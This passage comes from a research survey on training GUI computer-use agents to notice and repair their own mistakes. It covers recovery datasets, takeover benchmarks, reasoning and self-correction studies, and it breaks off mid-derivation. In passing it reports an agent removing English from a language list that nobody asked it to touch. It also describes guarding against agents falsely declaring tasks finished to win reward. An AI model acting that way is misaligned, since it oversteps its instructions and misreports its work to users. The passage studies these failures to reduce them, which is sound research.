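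$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid u, h, o)\right].$$

What the model learns depends on the histories it sees in training. A model trained only on clean demonstrations, where every earlier step in $h$ is correct, never practises choosing an action after a wrong one. When it errs on a real task, it faces a kind of history that its training did not cover. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent-R* that agents that copy experts falter in real use mainly because they cannot recover from errors.

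Training on screens can also weaken abilities the model already had, as Bang and colleagues suspected had happened to the specialist agents they tested. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on InternVL2.5-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. One test showed the model the screens before and after an action and asked whether the action had achieved a stated purpose. Another asked which action would undo it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

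| Model | Action had failed | Action had worked | Choosing the undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screen training | 51.1 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| After ordinary screen training | 21.6 | 94.4 | 40.7 |
| After screen training with practice at these skills | 93.5 | 81.6 | 93.8 |

Ordinary training, which taught the model to locate, read and describe things on a screen, left it judging that nearly every action had worked. This happened before the model had copied any demonstrations. The strong scores in the last row are less surprising than they look, because the practice questions had the same format as the test and came from the same collections of phone tasks.

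### How training mistakes differ from real ones

Some demonstrations contain mistakes. AgentNet, the dataset used to train the OpenCUA agents, has about 22,600 human demonstrations, including people's slips, with a written reflection on each step. But people who know the goal mostly make execution errors, such as misclicks, typing errors and wrong menu choices. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 runs from AgentNet and 100 from GUI-Reflection's training data, and estimated that execution errors made up 84.3% of root causes in AgentNet and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection's data. Among the agent failures they collected themselves, the share was 19.1%.

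AgentNet's reflections compare the screens just before and just after each step, so they don't cover mistakes that surface later. In GUI-Reflection's data, every mistake is visible immediately, and the runs average 3.8 steps. But the median delay in Hu and colleagues' failures was 17 steps, longer than most GUI-Reflection runs.

The gap in error types is probably smaller than the figures of 84% and 19% suggest, because Hu and colleagues counted only mistakes that ruined a run, and about half of the errors that Bu and colleagues labeled were execution errors. Still, the mistakes that agents fail to repair are the ones that matter for choosing training data.

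Agents trained on human demonstrations don't automatically learn even the simplest recovery. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports that its agents may keep repeating a wrong action that has no visible effect.

### Manufactured mistakes and joined runs

To turn an error-free demonstration into a training example of recovery, researchers need a wrong action and the screen that follows it. Wu, Ma and colleagues found two ways to get both without running any software.

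One way to turn a recorded demonstration into an example of a mistake is to keep the action and change the goal. For example, if the demonstration opens the Bluetooth settings, a model can rewrite the instruction to ask for the Wi-Fi settings. The recorded action is then a natural mistake, and the next recorded screen shows its result. The other way is to insert an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, and show the same screen twice. In both cases, a model then writes new reasoning for the next step, in which the agent recognises the mistake and either goes back or carries on correctly.

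Wu, Ma and colleagues then had their agent attempt tasks in 11 Android apps. When a run failed, a model found the first wrong action and wrote two lessons from it, one giving the right action at that step and one giving the repair at the next step. On the harder tasks, the agent succeeded 14.6% of the time without training on reflection, 23.6% after training on the manufactured mistakes, and 34.7% after also training on the lessons from its own failed runs.

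Practice at repair explains only part of those last 11 points, because the training examples from failed runs also included the correct steps before the first mistake, which the simpler method discarded with the rest of the run. Every repair in this data comes immediately after its mistake, so the agent gets no practice at finding an error made ten steps earlier.

Yuan and colleagues designed Agent-R for agents in interactive environments in general. It uses a tree search to produce many of the agent's own runs of the same task and sorts them into good and bad by their final reward. It then builds revision examples that begin like a bad run and end like a good one. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains that the search is used only to collect training data, not while the finished agent works, and that the reward a run needs to count as good rises as training proceeds.

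### RoTS: a tree of runs

Bu and colleagues used the tree in desktop software to look for mistakes. Their method, Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis (RoTS), starts from 20,000 tasks, each with a saved initial state, and three agents: UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OpenCUA-7B and the larger Qwen3-VL-Plus.

An agent first attempts each task in four separate runs. The program joins them into a tree in which every screenshot is a node and every action a branch, so runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. An AI judge marks each run as a success or a failure. In a check on 500 tasks, it agreed with human experts 90% of the time. In each of 32 rounds, the program then normally adds one run that branches off a successful run and one that branches off a failed run, for a total of 68 runs per task and agent.

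The branches off successful runs are meant to uncover new mistakes, so they start from states where the agent is likely to go wrong. At each state on a successful run, the agent proposes several next actions, and a critic model judges whether each is right. If $r$ is the share judged right, the state's score is

$$f = (1-r) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{\text{parent}}+1)}{V+1}}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of times the program has branched from this state, $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count for the state before it, and $c$ is a constant, set to 0.25 as in Agent-R. The first term is large for states where the agent often makes mistakes, and the second is large for states from which the program has rarely branched.

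Suppose the agent gets half its proposals right at state A and three quarters right at state B. The program has branched 15 times from each state's parent, seven times from A, and never from B. Each state's score is the agent's error rate there plus a bonus that is larger for states the program has branched from less often. A scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and B scores 0.25 + 0.42 = 0.67, so the program picks B, although the agent is more reliable there. It replays the recorded actions to reach B and lets the agent continue, even if it makes mistakes.

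A second model looks for the step that went wrong in each failed run. It compares the run with neighbouring branches of the tree, including any that succeeded, then writes advice and gives each suspect step a priority. The program chooses a step with the same formula, using the priority in place of $1-r$. It replays the run up to that step, mistakes included, and an agent continues from there using the advice.

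One task shows how the two halves of the method work together. An agent had finished changing a computer's language settings and should have stopped. When the program branched from that state, the agent instead removed English from the list, which nobody had asked for. Two steps later, the other half of the method began, and the agent received the advice "You should restore English, as the goal does not specify its removal." The agent put English back and completed the task.

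The advice helps only modestly. On GUI-RobustEval, the researchers' takeover test, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 42.9% of tasks when it continued from the mistake without advice and 46.1% with advice. Much of the recovery data therefore comes from trying many times and keeping the successful attempts.

### Filtering the steps

Bu and colleagues select individual steps instead of whole runs, because a successful run can include bad actions and a failed run can include good ones. They first discard runs whose replay did not reproduce the recorded screens. One critic then removes steps that don't fit a sensible plan, and another removes steps whose action didn't have its intended result. On 200 steps, the critics agreed with people 88.7% and 90.6% of the time, so some bad steps must remain.

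Another model separates reflective steps from ordinary ones. A step counts as reflective only if the agent recognizes in its reasoning that an earlier action was wrong and sets out a correction. For example, a step with the reasoning "The last step worked, so now I'll save" is ordinary.

The model learns to produce only the selected action and its reasoning. It reads earlier steps, including the mistakes, as history but doesn't learn to imitate them. The training data leaves out the advice. The final set has 720,000 ordinary steps and 80,000 reflective ones. Producing the underlying runs took 16 days and cost about $48,100.

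### How much practice at recovery, and of what kind

Bu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of 100,000 steps to see which parts of the training data mattered. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Ordinary steps | Reflective steps | Recognised the mistake | Finished after the mistake | Finished OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
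| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 RoTS | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| 90,000 RoTS | 10,000 RoTS | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

The middle two rows give the cleanest comparison. They differ in one tenth of the training data, which was either people's reflections on their own mistakes or agents' repairs of agents' mistakes. Switching from the first to the second raised the completion rate after a mistake from 11.5% to 19.5%. Success from a clean start rose by only 2.7 points, as one would expect if the new data mainly taught recovery.

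The model finished 12.1% of tasks after a mistake when the whole training budget went to separate runs from the start. With the same budget, branching from fragile states alone raised this to 14.4%, branching from failures alone raised it to 18.1%, and using both raised it to 22.1%.

Success on OSWorld was highest, at 21.4%, when 10% of the training steps were reflective. It was 18.5% with no reflective steps and 14.8% with 30%. The total stayed at 100,000 steps, so a larger reflective share left fewer ordinary steps, but that can explain only part of the 6.6-point fall between the 10% and 30% mixtures. Increasing the data tenfold raised success by 15 points, so losing about a fifth of the ordinary steps should lower it by roughly two points.

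The more likely cause is that a model learns to expect mistakes when three in ten of its training steps describe one. Even the finished RoTS model, trained at the 10% share, sometimes assumed a mistake it had not made. While looking for discounted shirts, it reached a page that had not fully loaded, decided it was on the wrong page and went back twice, though it could have continued from where it was.

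Bu and colleagues also limited how many steps a repair could take to reach the end of the task. Completion after a mistake was 20.7% with repairs of up to five steps and 22.1% with no limit. Longer repairs therefore added little on this test, in which agents take over at most five steps after the mistake. The result is weak evidence about errors that stay hidden for 20 steps.

After training on the full data set, RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 3.9% for the model it started from. Most of that gain must come from ordinary skill at using a computer. A better sign of its ability to recover is how slowly its performance fell as mistakes got older. Between takeover depths 1 and 5, its completion rate fell by 21%, from 41.8% to 33.2%, while OpenCUA-32B's fell by 30%.

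The gains were broad, but RoTS-32B still failed most of the tasks that involved the hardest mistakes. It completed 53.9% of tasks after an action with no effect, but only 20.9% after working on the wrong file or cell range and 17.4% after failing to stop in time.

### ReRail: hints that disappear

RoTS trains a model on short tasks. Hu and colleagues' method, ReRail, applies the same idea to long office workflows in which an early mistake spreads into later work. As in their takeover tests, they collected failures by six agents, traced each failure to its root cause and restored the computer to a state at or after that point. None of the training workflows appear in the test set.

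The model they wanted to train, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then tried to finish the task with help. The help came in three levels:

1. The hint identifies the wrong step.
2. It adds the evidence that contradicts that step.
3. It also lists the data that the mistake affected.

For the wrong tax return, the hints would first point to the click that opened the 2023 return, then mention that the previous page also listed one for 2024, and finally name the places where the agent had entered the wrong wage. The model got up to eight attempts at each hint level. If all 24 failed, a teacher model got one attempt with the fullest hint.

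The program kept the first continuation that passed the task's final check. It then removed the hint from the input, and Hu and colleagues also deleted any information in the continuation that could only have come from the hint. If the hint were left in, the model would learn to repair mistakes only when someone points them out. Each training example is therefore a faulty history followed by a repair, with nothing between them that points out the mistake. Training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(r^* \mid l, H_c)$, where $l$ is the instruction, $H_c$ the faulty history and $r^*$ the verified continuation.

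The model wrote its repair with information about where the mistake was, but it must learn to produce that repair without this information. If the evidence of the mistake is no longer in the history, the example may teach the model to flag a possible mistake that nothing on the screen supports.

ReRail produced 8,577 recoveries on 377 workflows. The runs average 60 steps, and 67.5% of them span several applications. Every example begins with a mistake, but only some of the steps that the model learns from are reflective, because the rest of the continuation after a repair is ordinary work on the task. The dataset therefore does not necessarily conflict with Bu and colleagues' finding that 10% is the best share of reflective training data.

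### The control

Extra training on office tasks would probably have helped the model even without examples of mistakes. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a second copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The table compares the two copies, with results in per cent. The three recovery columns cover the original model's own failures, averaged over takeover depths. Full completion means success in at least one of three attempts.

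| Training data | Error awareness | Checklist credit after takeover | Full completion after takeover | Clean start, MyPCBench | Clean start, Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

On MyPCBench, the set of short office tasks from which the researchers built their workflows, success from a clean start rose by 4.6 points after training on successful runs and by 15.3 points after training on recoveries. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that training on recoveries teaches agents something that training on successful runs does not, and that it also helps on tasks with no planted mistakes.

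The training workflows were based on MyPCBench tasks, so both trained copies had been trained on material related to that benchmark. Odysseys avoids this problem because it uses live websites outside the training environment. The copy trained on recoveries still outscored the copy trained on successful runs there, but by a smaller margin of 6.5 points, or about 13 of the 200 tasks.

The control doesn't rule out every other explanation. Successful runs come only from workflows that some agent finished, while recoveries can come from workflows that every agent failed at first, so the recovery set may contain harder material. It may also contain more expert material, since the teacher model made about 3,350 attempts at cases that the base model couldn't solve, compared with 8,577 finished examples.

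The trained model also did better than some other agents on those agents' own failures. When it took over right after Kimi-K3's mistakes, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3, although Kimi-K3 is far better from a clean start. The comparison favours the trained model because Kimi-K3 had already failed every one of these tasks. By a depth of 20 steps, Kimi-K3 was ahead, with 23.1% to the trained model's 15.2%.

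### Other ways to learn from failure

Training can also use failures to make mistakes rarer. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that learns by trial and error in a particular program, and penalizing the actions that led to failure improved its results further. This mainly lowers $p$, the chance of a mistake in the earlier arithmetic, while RoTS and ReRail try to raise $q$, the chance of repairing one.

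*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turned failed runs into training examples through error analysis and self-correction. The resulting agent, EvoCUA-32B, reached 56.7% on OSWorld but completed at most 6.4% of its tasks in Hu and colleagues' takeover tests, so training on failures evidently doesn't guarantee recovery on longer tasks.

Developers can also use failures to improve an agent without changing its model. In *Learning from Failure*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose why runs failed, propose remedies and write patches for the agent's code, which people checked lightly. The patches raised OpenCUA-72B's success on OSWorld from 42.3% to 48.9%, or about 24 more tasks, with modest extra computation while the agent works. How well such patches work on other tasks depends on whether they fix general weaknesses or quirks of the tasks that exposed them.

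Zhang and colleagues' system traces the root cause of an individual failed OSWorld run and gives the agent guidance for another attempt. Agents completed more of the failed tasks with this guidance, and with continual re-runs the results came close to those with human diagnosis. But the method requires a task that the user can safely restart, so it doesn't help once an agent has sent the wrong email.

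### Small models and home-made tests

All the models that learned recovery in these studies were fairly small, from 7 to 35 billion parameters, and were weak at the tasks to begin with, which limits what the results can show about full recovery. At takeover depths of 20 and 25 steps, neither the original model nor the one trained with ReRail completed any of the tasks that the original had failed. The trained model's awareness at depth 25 was nearly double the original's, at 29.0% compared with 15.6%, and its checklist credit was 14.3% compared with 3.9%. But a model that solves 24.5% of short tasks would solve only about 1.5% of chains of three if its chances on each were independent, so it might fail most of these cases even if it repaired every inherited mistake.

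The people who built the training methods also designed the tests of recovery. Bu and colleagues kept their training tasks separate from GUI-RobustEval, and Hu and colleagues kept their training and test workflows apart, but each team decided what counts as a mistake and a repair in both training and testing. Bu and colleagues disclose that they all work for Alibaba Cloud, which developed both RoTS and the Qwen vision models they tested. The gains on OSWorld, MyPCBench and Odysseys are more reliable evidence because other groups designed those benchmarks, though they measure overall success rather than recovery specifically.

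Particular caution is needed with the awareness scores of agents trained on RoTS, because the same model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, rewrote the reasoning in RoTS's training steps and judged in GUI-RobustEval whether an agent had recognised its mistake. An agent trained on that reasoning may learn to phrase its doubts in a way the judge readily accepts. The researchers checked the judge against people on three other agents, so they did not test for this.

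Hu and colleagues' test states all contain an error, so an agent that always suspected one would score perfectly on awareness. Their model's better clean-start results suggest that it didn't learn to do this. A more direct test would be to give the model error-free histories and count how often it tried to repair them.

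## Whether reasoning training improves recovery

RoTS and ReRail teach recovery by putting repairs into the training data. In reasoning training, developers instead have a model write out a long chain of thought on many problems, without demonstrations of repair, and reward it only when the final answer is correct. The model is more likely to be rewarded if it catches its own mistakes, so it learns to recheck its work and switch approaches. It is less clear whether this also helps an agent fix its mistakes in a spreadsheet.

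### What rechecking does in text

Models with this training often stop partway through a problem, reconsider and go back, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much difference the habit makes. Tsui took a wrong statement, such as one plus one being three, and placed it either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Everything else stayed the same. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, its blind spot is

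$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

A blind-spot score of 0 means a model corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and a score of 1 means it never corrects its own. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 64.5%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets shrank its blind spot on maths problems by 76%, although almost none of the examples were about maths. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B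 reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning switched off, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning on.

So these models could already correct many planted errors, and reasoning training mostly made them more likely to do so. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also suggests this. Every model it tested corrected some planted errors, including models without reasoning training. But all except DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, became meaningfully less accurate after errors were planted.

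Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning is necessary. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning produced usable self-correction and supervised training did not. Tsui's small training run was supervised, though a reasoning model had written its training examples.

Models correct planted errors more easily than real ones. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that can't spot a mistake in someone else's work won't gain much from rechecking its own.

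### Correcting an answer without outside feedback

Evidence against self-correction predates reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

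GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising correct answers. The models could sometimes improve an answer, but they couldn't tell which answers needed improving. The same weakness makes false alarms harmful in a checking loop.

Huang and colleagues also found that, with nine responses per problem, a majority vote got 88.2% of the maths problems right, while a debate among copies of the model got 83.0%. An agent on a live computer can't easily take a majority vote over several attempts, because each attempt changes the computer.

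This result was weaker but still held in models trained to reason. Yang and colleagues planted four kinds of bad thought in the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: empty rambling, work on an unrelated question, work on a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution. When asked to judge these thoughts, the models usually recognised the first three kinds but had trouble with wrong solutions. When the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning, the models often continued from them and scored much worse. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full-length detours, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problem from scratch. Larger models were more likely to follow a short irrelevant thought.

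This is compatible with Tsui's finding of almost no blind spot, because the blind spot compares how well a model corrects its own errors with how well it corrects the user's, and a model can be equally bad at both. An 8-billion-parameter version of R1, which both studies tested, had a blind spot close to zero but failed about half of Tsui's hardest cases, reaching the right answer in 49.1% when the error was the user's and 48.9% when the error was its own.

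Yang and colleagues' test resembles an agent's situation because an agent's history also contains its earlier reasoning, but an agent keeps receiving new screenshots. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that self-correction works better with outside evidence of this kind, though a screenshot helps only if it contradicts the mistake.

### Fewer mistakes, but deeper ones

Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that self-correction will get harder as models improve. Li (2026) proposed this idea in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* as the error depth hypothesis. It holds that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but more of them are misunderstandings of the problem, which rechecking rarely fixes. Li gave three older chat models 500 school maths problems and asked each to correct the ones it had got wrong.

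| Model | Right at first | Mistakes | Fixed in one review | Fixed within three rounds | Misread problem or faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 29.1% | 60.8% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 26.8% | 67.9% | 38% |

The one-review result is weak evidence for the hypothesis. DeepSeek-Chat fixed five of 30 mistakes (16.7%), and the margin of error, 6% to 35%, includes both other models' rates. The models also classified their own mistakes. Even if those labels are correct, Claude 3 Haiku made many more deep errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo but fixed about the same share.

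The gap after three rounds is too large to be chance, but it may be weak evidence about depth. A model that misses a third of school maths problems probably misses many it could solve on another try, while the 30 problems DeepSeek-Chat missed may be hard or have wrong answer keys.

None of the three models had long reasoning training. But if that training removes the mistakes that are easy to catch, an agent's measured recovery rate could fall as the agent improves. There is some sign of this in graphical-interface tasks, where the ReRail-trained model missed a larger share of Kimi-K3's mistakes than of those made by the much weaker EvoCUA-32B.

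### AndroidFlux

The most direct evidence on reasoning and recovery in graphical interfaces comes from phone tasks. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) built a takeover test on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks that agents carry out on an emulated Android phone and that a program checks at the end.

Six agents attempted 112 of the tasks, and people reviewed all 672 runs step by step to find the first error, meaning the earliest step that failed to move the task forward. This standard is looser than Hu and colleagues' root cause, because a first error need not have caused the run to fail. The researchers kept one run per task, which gave 80 cases. A larger set of 312 cases comes from 21 agents, and Gemini Flash 3.0 identified the errors in it. Compared with human labels, 90.8% of the steps Gemini flagged were correct, but it missed about half of all errors.

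Each case can start at several checkpoints:

- **Before the error:** the agent takes over one, three or five steps earlier, with only correct work behind it.
- **At the error:** the wrong action has just taken effect.
- **One action later:** the harness has also carried out one further action, taken either from a run that went on to succeed or from one that went on to fail.

The harness converts the history into each agent's usual format, as in GUI-RobustEval, and removes any mention of an error. The agent succeeds only if it completes the whole task.

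Lim and colleagues ran 34 agents and model versions on the human-verified cases. Agents trained specifically on screens tended to do better than general models. For example, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 40.0% of the cases when starting from the error, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, completed 28.75%. Agents' success from a clean start only partly predicted their recovery.

AndroidFlux also gives a rough test of the error depth hypothesis. General models that had not produced any of the 80 runs completed 61.0% of the cases that began with Gemini Flash 3.0's errors, but only 10.0% of those that began with errors by Qwen3-VL-2B, the weakest of the six source agents. In this test, the weakest agent's mistakes were the hardest to recover from. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the type of error. After a botched tap, the plan is still intact and the next agent can redo the tap,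 but an agent on the wrong route must first realise that the route is wrong. Half of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors were wrong routes. The comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only 10 to 17 replayed cases for these two sources, on different tasks.

### Reasoning on and off

The researchers compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning to isolate its effect. They switched reasoning on or off in Gemini Flash 3.0, but the Qwen3-VL and GUI-Owl pairs are separately trained versions that may also differ in other ways.

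The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first without reasoning and then with it. The clean-start column covers the same tasks as the 312 cases. The first six models come from the researchers' own comparison, and the last three come from their fuller results.

| Model | At the error, 80 cases | At the error, 312 cases | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.0 → 17.5 | 34.0 → 21.2 | 45.2 → 26.0 |
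| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 41.25 → 27.5 | 46.8 → 39.7 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.75 → 16.25 | 29.5 → 27.9 | 49.0 → 29.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.5 → 41.25 | 44.6 → 47.4 | – |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32.5 → 37.5 | 36.2 → 44.6 | 62.5 → 67.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5 → 45.0 | 32.1 → 42.6 | – |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 40.0 → 30.0 | 44.2 → 40.1 | 62.5 → 51.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.25 → 12.5 | 32.4 → 21.8 | 38.5 → 23.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 28.2 → 37.8 | 33.7 → 50.0 |

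Lim and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves recovery only in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on graphical interfaces. They put GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and GPT-5.6 Terra in that group and the first four models outside it.

The conclusion depends heavily on which models belong in which group. Lim and colleagues give no source for how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Terra, and elsewhere in the paper they list it as a general model. Without Terra, the favourable group has only one model, whose gain on the human-verified cases is four tasks out of 80. When the researchers repeated the test four times with each of six agents, the results varied by two to seven tasks (2.5 to 8.75 points).

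Two of the three omitted pairs also show the opposite pattern. The screen-trained GUI-Owl-1.5-8B recovered less often with reasoning, while Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers class as general, recovered more often.

In all six pairs with a clean-start score, reasoning either raised both clean-start success and recovery or lowered both, and in five of the six, clean-start success changed more. So reasoning seems to have made these agents better or worse at using a phone in general, with little evidence of a separate effect on recovery.

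Some of the harm may come from the test set-up. Qwen3-VL-32B's developers report that it completes 57.3% of AndroidWorld tasks without reasoning and 63.7% with it, but Lim and colleagues measured 50.9% without and 29.3% with. The reasoning version of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 72.4% of the tasks in their ordinary emulator but 54.3% in the containerised one they used for the recovery tests, while the version without reasoning scored only about three points lower in the containers. Something about the containers, perhaps timing, seems to lower the scores of models that reason at length. If so, the losses in the table are a poor guide to what reasoning does elsewhere.

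The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger. With reasoning on at medium effort, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 14 more of the 80 tasks than it did with reasoning off, and it also improved on the larger set. At least one current model therefore recovers considerably better when it reasons, whatever the cause.

Half of the 312 runs that supplied the errors lasted ten steps or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about a 300-step desktop task, where an agent may have to doubt something it read 40 steps ago. The main comparison also turns reasoning on or off without varying the amount. Doubting earlier work doesn't guarantee that an agent will fix its mistakes, since phrases that signal a change of course were more common in *CURA*'s failed runs than in its successful ones.

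### Another try or the right next step

Lim and colleagues also used the checkpoints to compare two ways of helping an agent: rewinding, which returns it to just before the error, and injection, which leaves the error in place and supplies one good action. They measured the benefit of rewinding as the success rate from one step before the error minus the rate from the error itself, and that of injection as the success rate after the good action minus the rate after the bad one. The table shows the average benefits across 18 agents on the larger set, in percentage points.

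| Steps before the error | Gain from rewinding | Gain from injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +8.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | +7.7 | +7.6 |
| 7 or more | +3.4 | +5.9 |

The difference between the two gains shifted by 12.2 points in favour of injection from the earliest group to the latest (uncertainty range 4.1 to 20.8), and it shifted the same way for 17 of the 18 agents. Lim and colleagues argue that late in a task, when the history is long, an agent needs the right next action more than another chance to reason.

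The two gains measure slightly different things. The gain from injection compares a good action with a bad one, so it overstates the benefit if the agent, left alone, would usually have chosen something better than the bad action. An agent that rewinds also gets to retry after a mistake that another agent usually made, and that it might never have made itself. In the longest runs (17 steps or more), the shift was only 3.3 points and indistinguishable from zero, so it's risky to assume the result holds for long tasks.

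### Reinforcement learning on failed states

If reinforcement learning on screens makes reasoning useful for recovery, such training should directly improve recovery. Lim and colleagues released 8,499 decision points for such training, split about evenly among points well before a run's first error, one step before it, just after it, and in successful runs.

The training is offline, meaning that the harness never carries out the actions the model proposes. At each decision point, Qwen3-VL-4B proposes eight actions, each with a short piece of reasoning, and a separate reward model gives action $i$ a score $r_i$. The share of the group that each action ties or beats is

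$$B_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\mathbb{1}[r_i \ge r_j],$$

and training makes an action more likely if its $B_i$ is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. A further rule sets $B_i$ to zero for declaring the task finished when it isn't, because the reward model might otherwise favour stopping early.

Each version trained on 2,400 decisions, and the researchers then tested it on 65 tasks.

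| Training decisions | Completed from a clean start | Completed from the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 14 |
| General screen decisions only | 15 | 11 |
| Just after an error only | 12 | 20 |
| 40% general, 35% just after, 25% just before | 18 | 17 |

Training only on states just after an error gave the best recovery but slightly lowered success from a clean start. Training on the mixture improved both, which resembles Bu and colleagues' finding that a modest share of reflective steps works best. But each version was trained only once, and two earlier runs, identical except for their random seed, differed by two tasks when started clean and by four when started from the error. The gain of six tasks is only a little larger than this noise.

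It's also odd that the method worked. Lim and colleagues tested the same reward model on 100 pairs of actions. They counted an action as better if more of 12 agents went on to finish the task from it. The reward model picked the better action 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Half of the pairs differed by only two agents, so the model may still catch obvious mistakes. If it doesn't, the gain may have come from the rule against stopping early, or from chance.

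### Reasoning that uses the history

Reasoning at length doesn't help an agent find an earlier mistake if the reasoning covers only the current screen. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents*, found that existing agents tended to treat each screen as a separate problem. They trained a small model, HAR-GUI-3B, to use its earlier actions in its reasoning.

After supervised training on screen tasks, the model attempted recorded steps, and the researchers collected the ones it got wrong. A larger model wrote up to three pieces of advice about each mistake. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the model saw its wrong action, the reasoning behind it and the advice, and tried again. Its reward was

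$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times (r_{\text{action}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{memory}}),$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reply has the required form and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{action}}$ rewards the right action and gives extra credit for accurate clicks, and $r_{\text{memory}}$ is 1 if a judge model finds that the reasoning refers to earlier steps. A second round removed the advice, as ReRail does with its hints, so that the model had to manage without it.

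HAR-GUI-3B chose the right action in 62.3% of steps on GUI-Odyssey, a set of recorded phone tasks, compared with 46.1% for the model it started from. On recorded food-delivery tasks in a Chinese payment app, averaging about ten steps, it got 82.8% of steps and 24.3% of whole tasks right. The original model got 51.2% of steps right and none of the whole tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of mistakes, the model's reasoning still largely ignored its history. Merely instructing the agent to consider its history could make it worse.

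The agent gets the memory reward for mentioning earlier steps, whether or not it draws the right conclusion from them. The tests also leave out most of recovery, because the earlier steps in a recorded task are correct and a wrong choice never changes the next screen. HAR-GUI-3B practised replacing a bad action before it had any consequences, so its scores can't show whether it would notice ten steps later that it had opened the wrong record.

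## Whether recovery has improved as fast as first-attempt success

Training that improved recovery usually also raised success from a clean start. Clean-start success includes runs in which the agent repaired its mistakes, so it is hard to tell from a newer model's higher score whether it makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them. To find out, researchers would need to count both mistakes and repairs for each model.

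### Fewer mistakes and more repairs

Duan and colleagues marked every mistake in ordinary runs and reported these counts for three models on OSWorld. The last row covers only tasks on which all three models made mistakes.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 304 | 339 | 343 |
| Mistakes | 588 | 343 | 271 |
| Mistakes per run | 1.93 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Share repaired | 45.6% | 65.9% | 60.9% |
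| Unrepaired mistakes per run | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Share repaired on shared tasks | 43.8% | 64.4% | 52.7% |

Unrepaired mistakes per run fell by two thirds, from 1.05, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have fallen to 0.55 if only the number of mistakes had changed, and to 0.66 if only the repair rate had changed. Making fewer mistakes therefore contributed somewhat more to the improvement than repairing a larger share of them.

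Unrepaired mistakes per run are the product of mistakes per run, $m$, and the share left unrepaired, $1-q$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each change gets a share of the total that doesn't depend on which one comes first:

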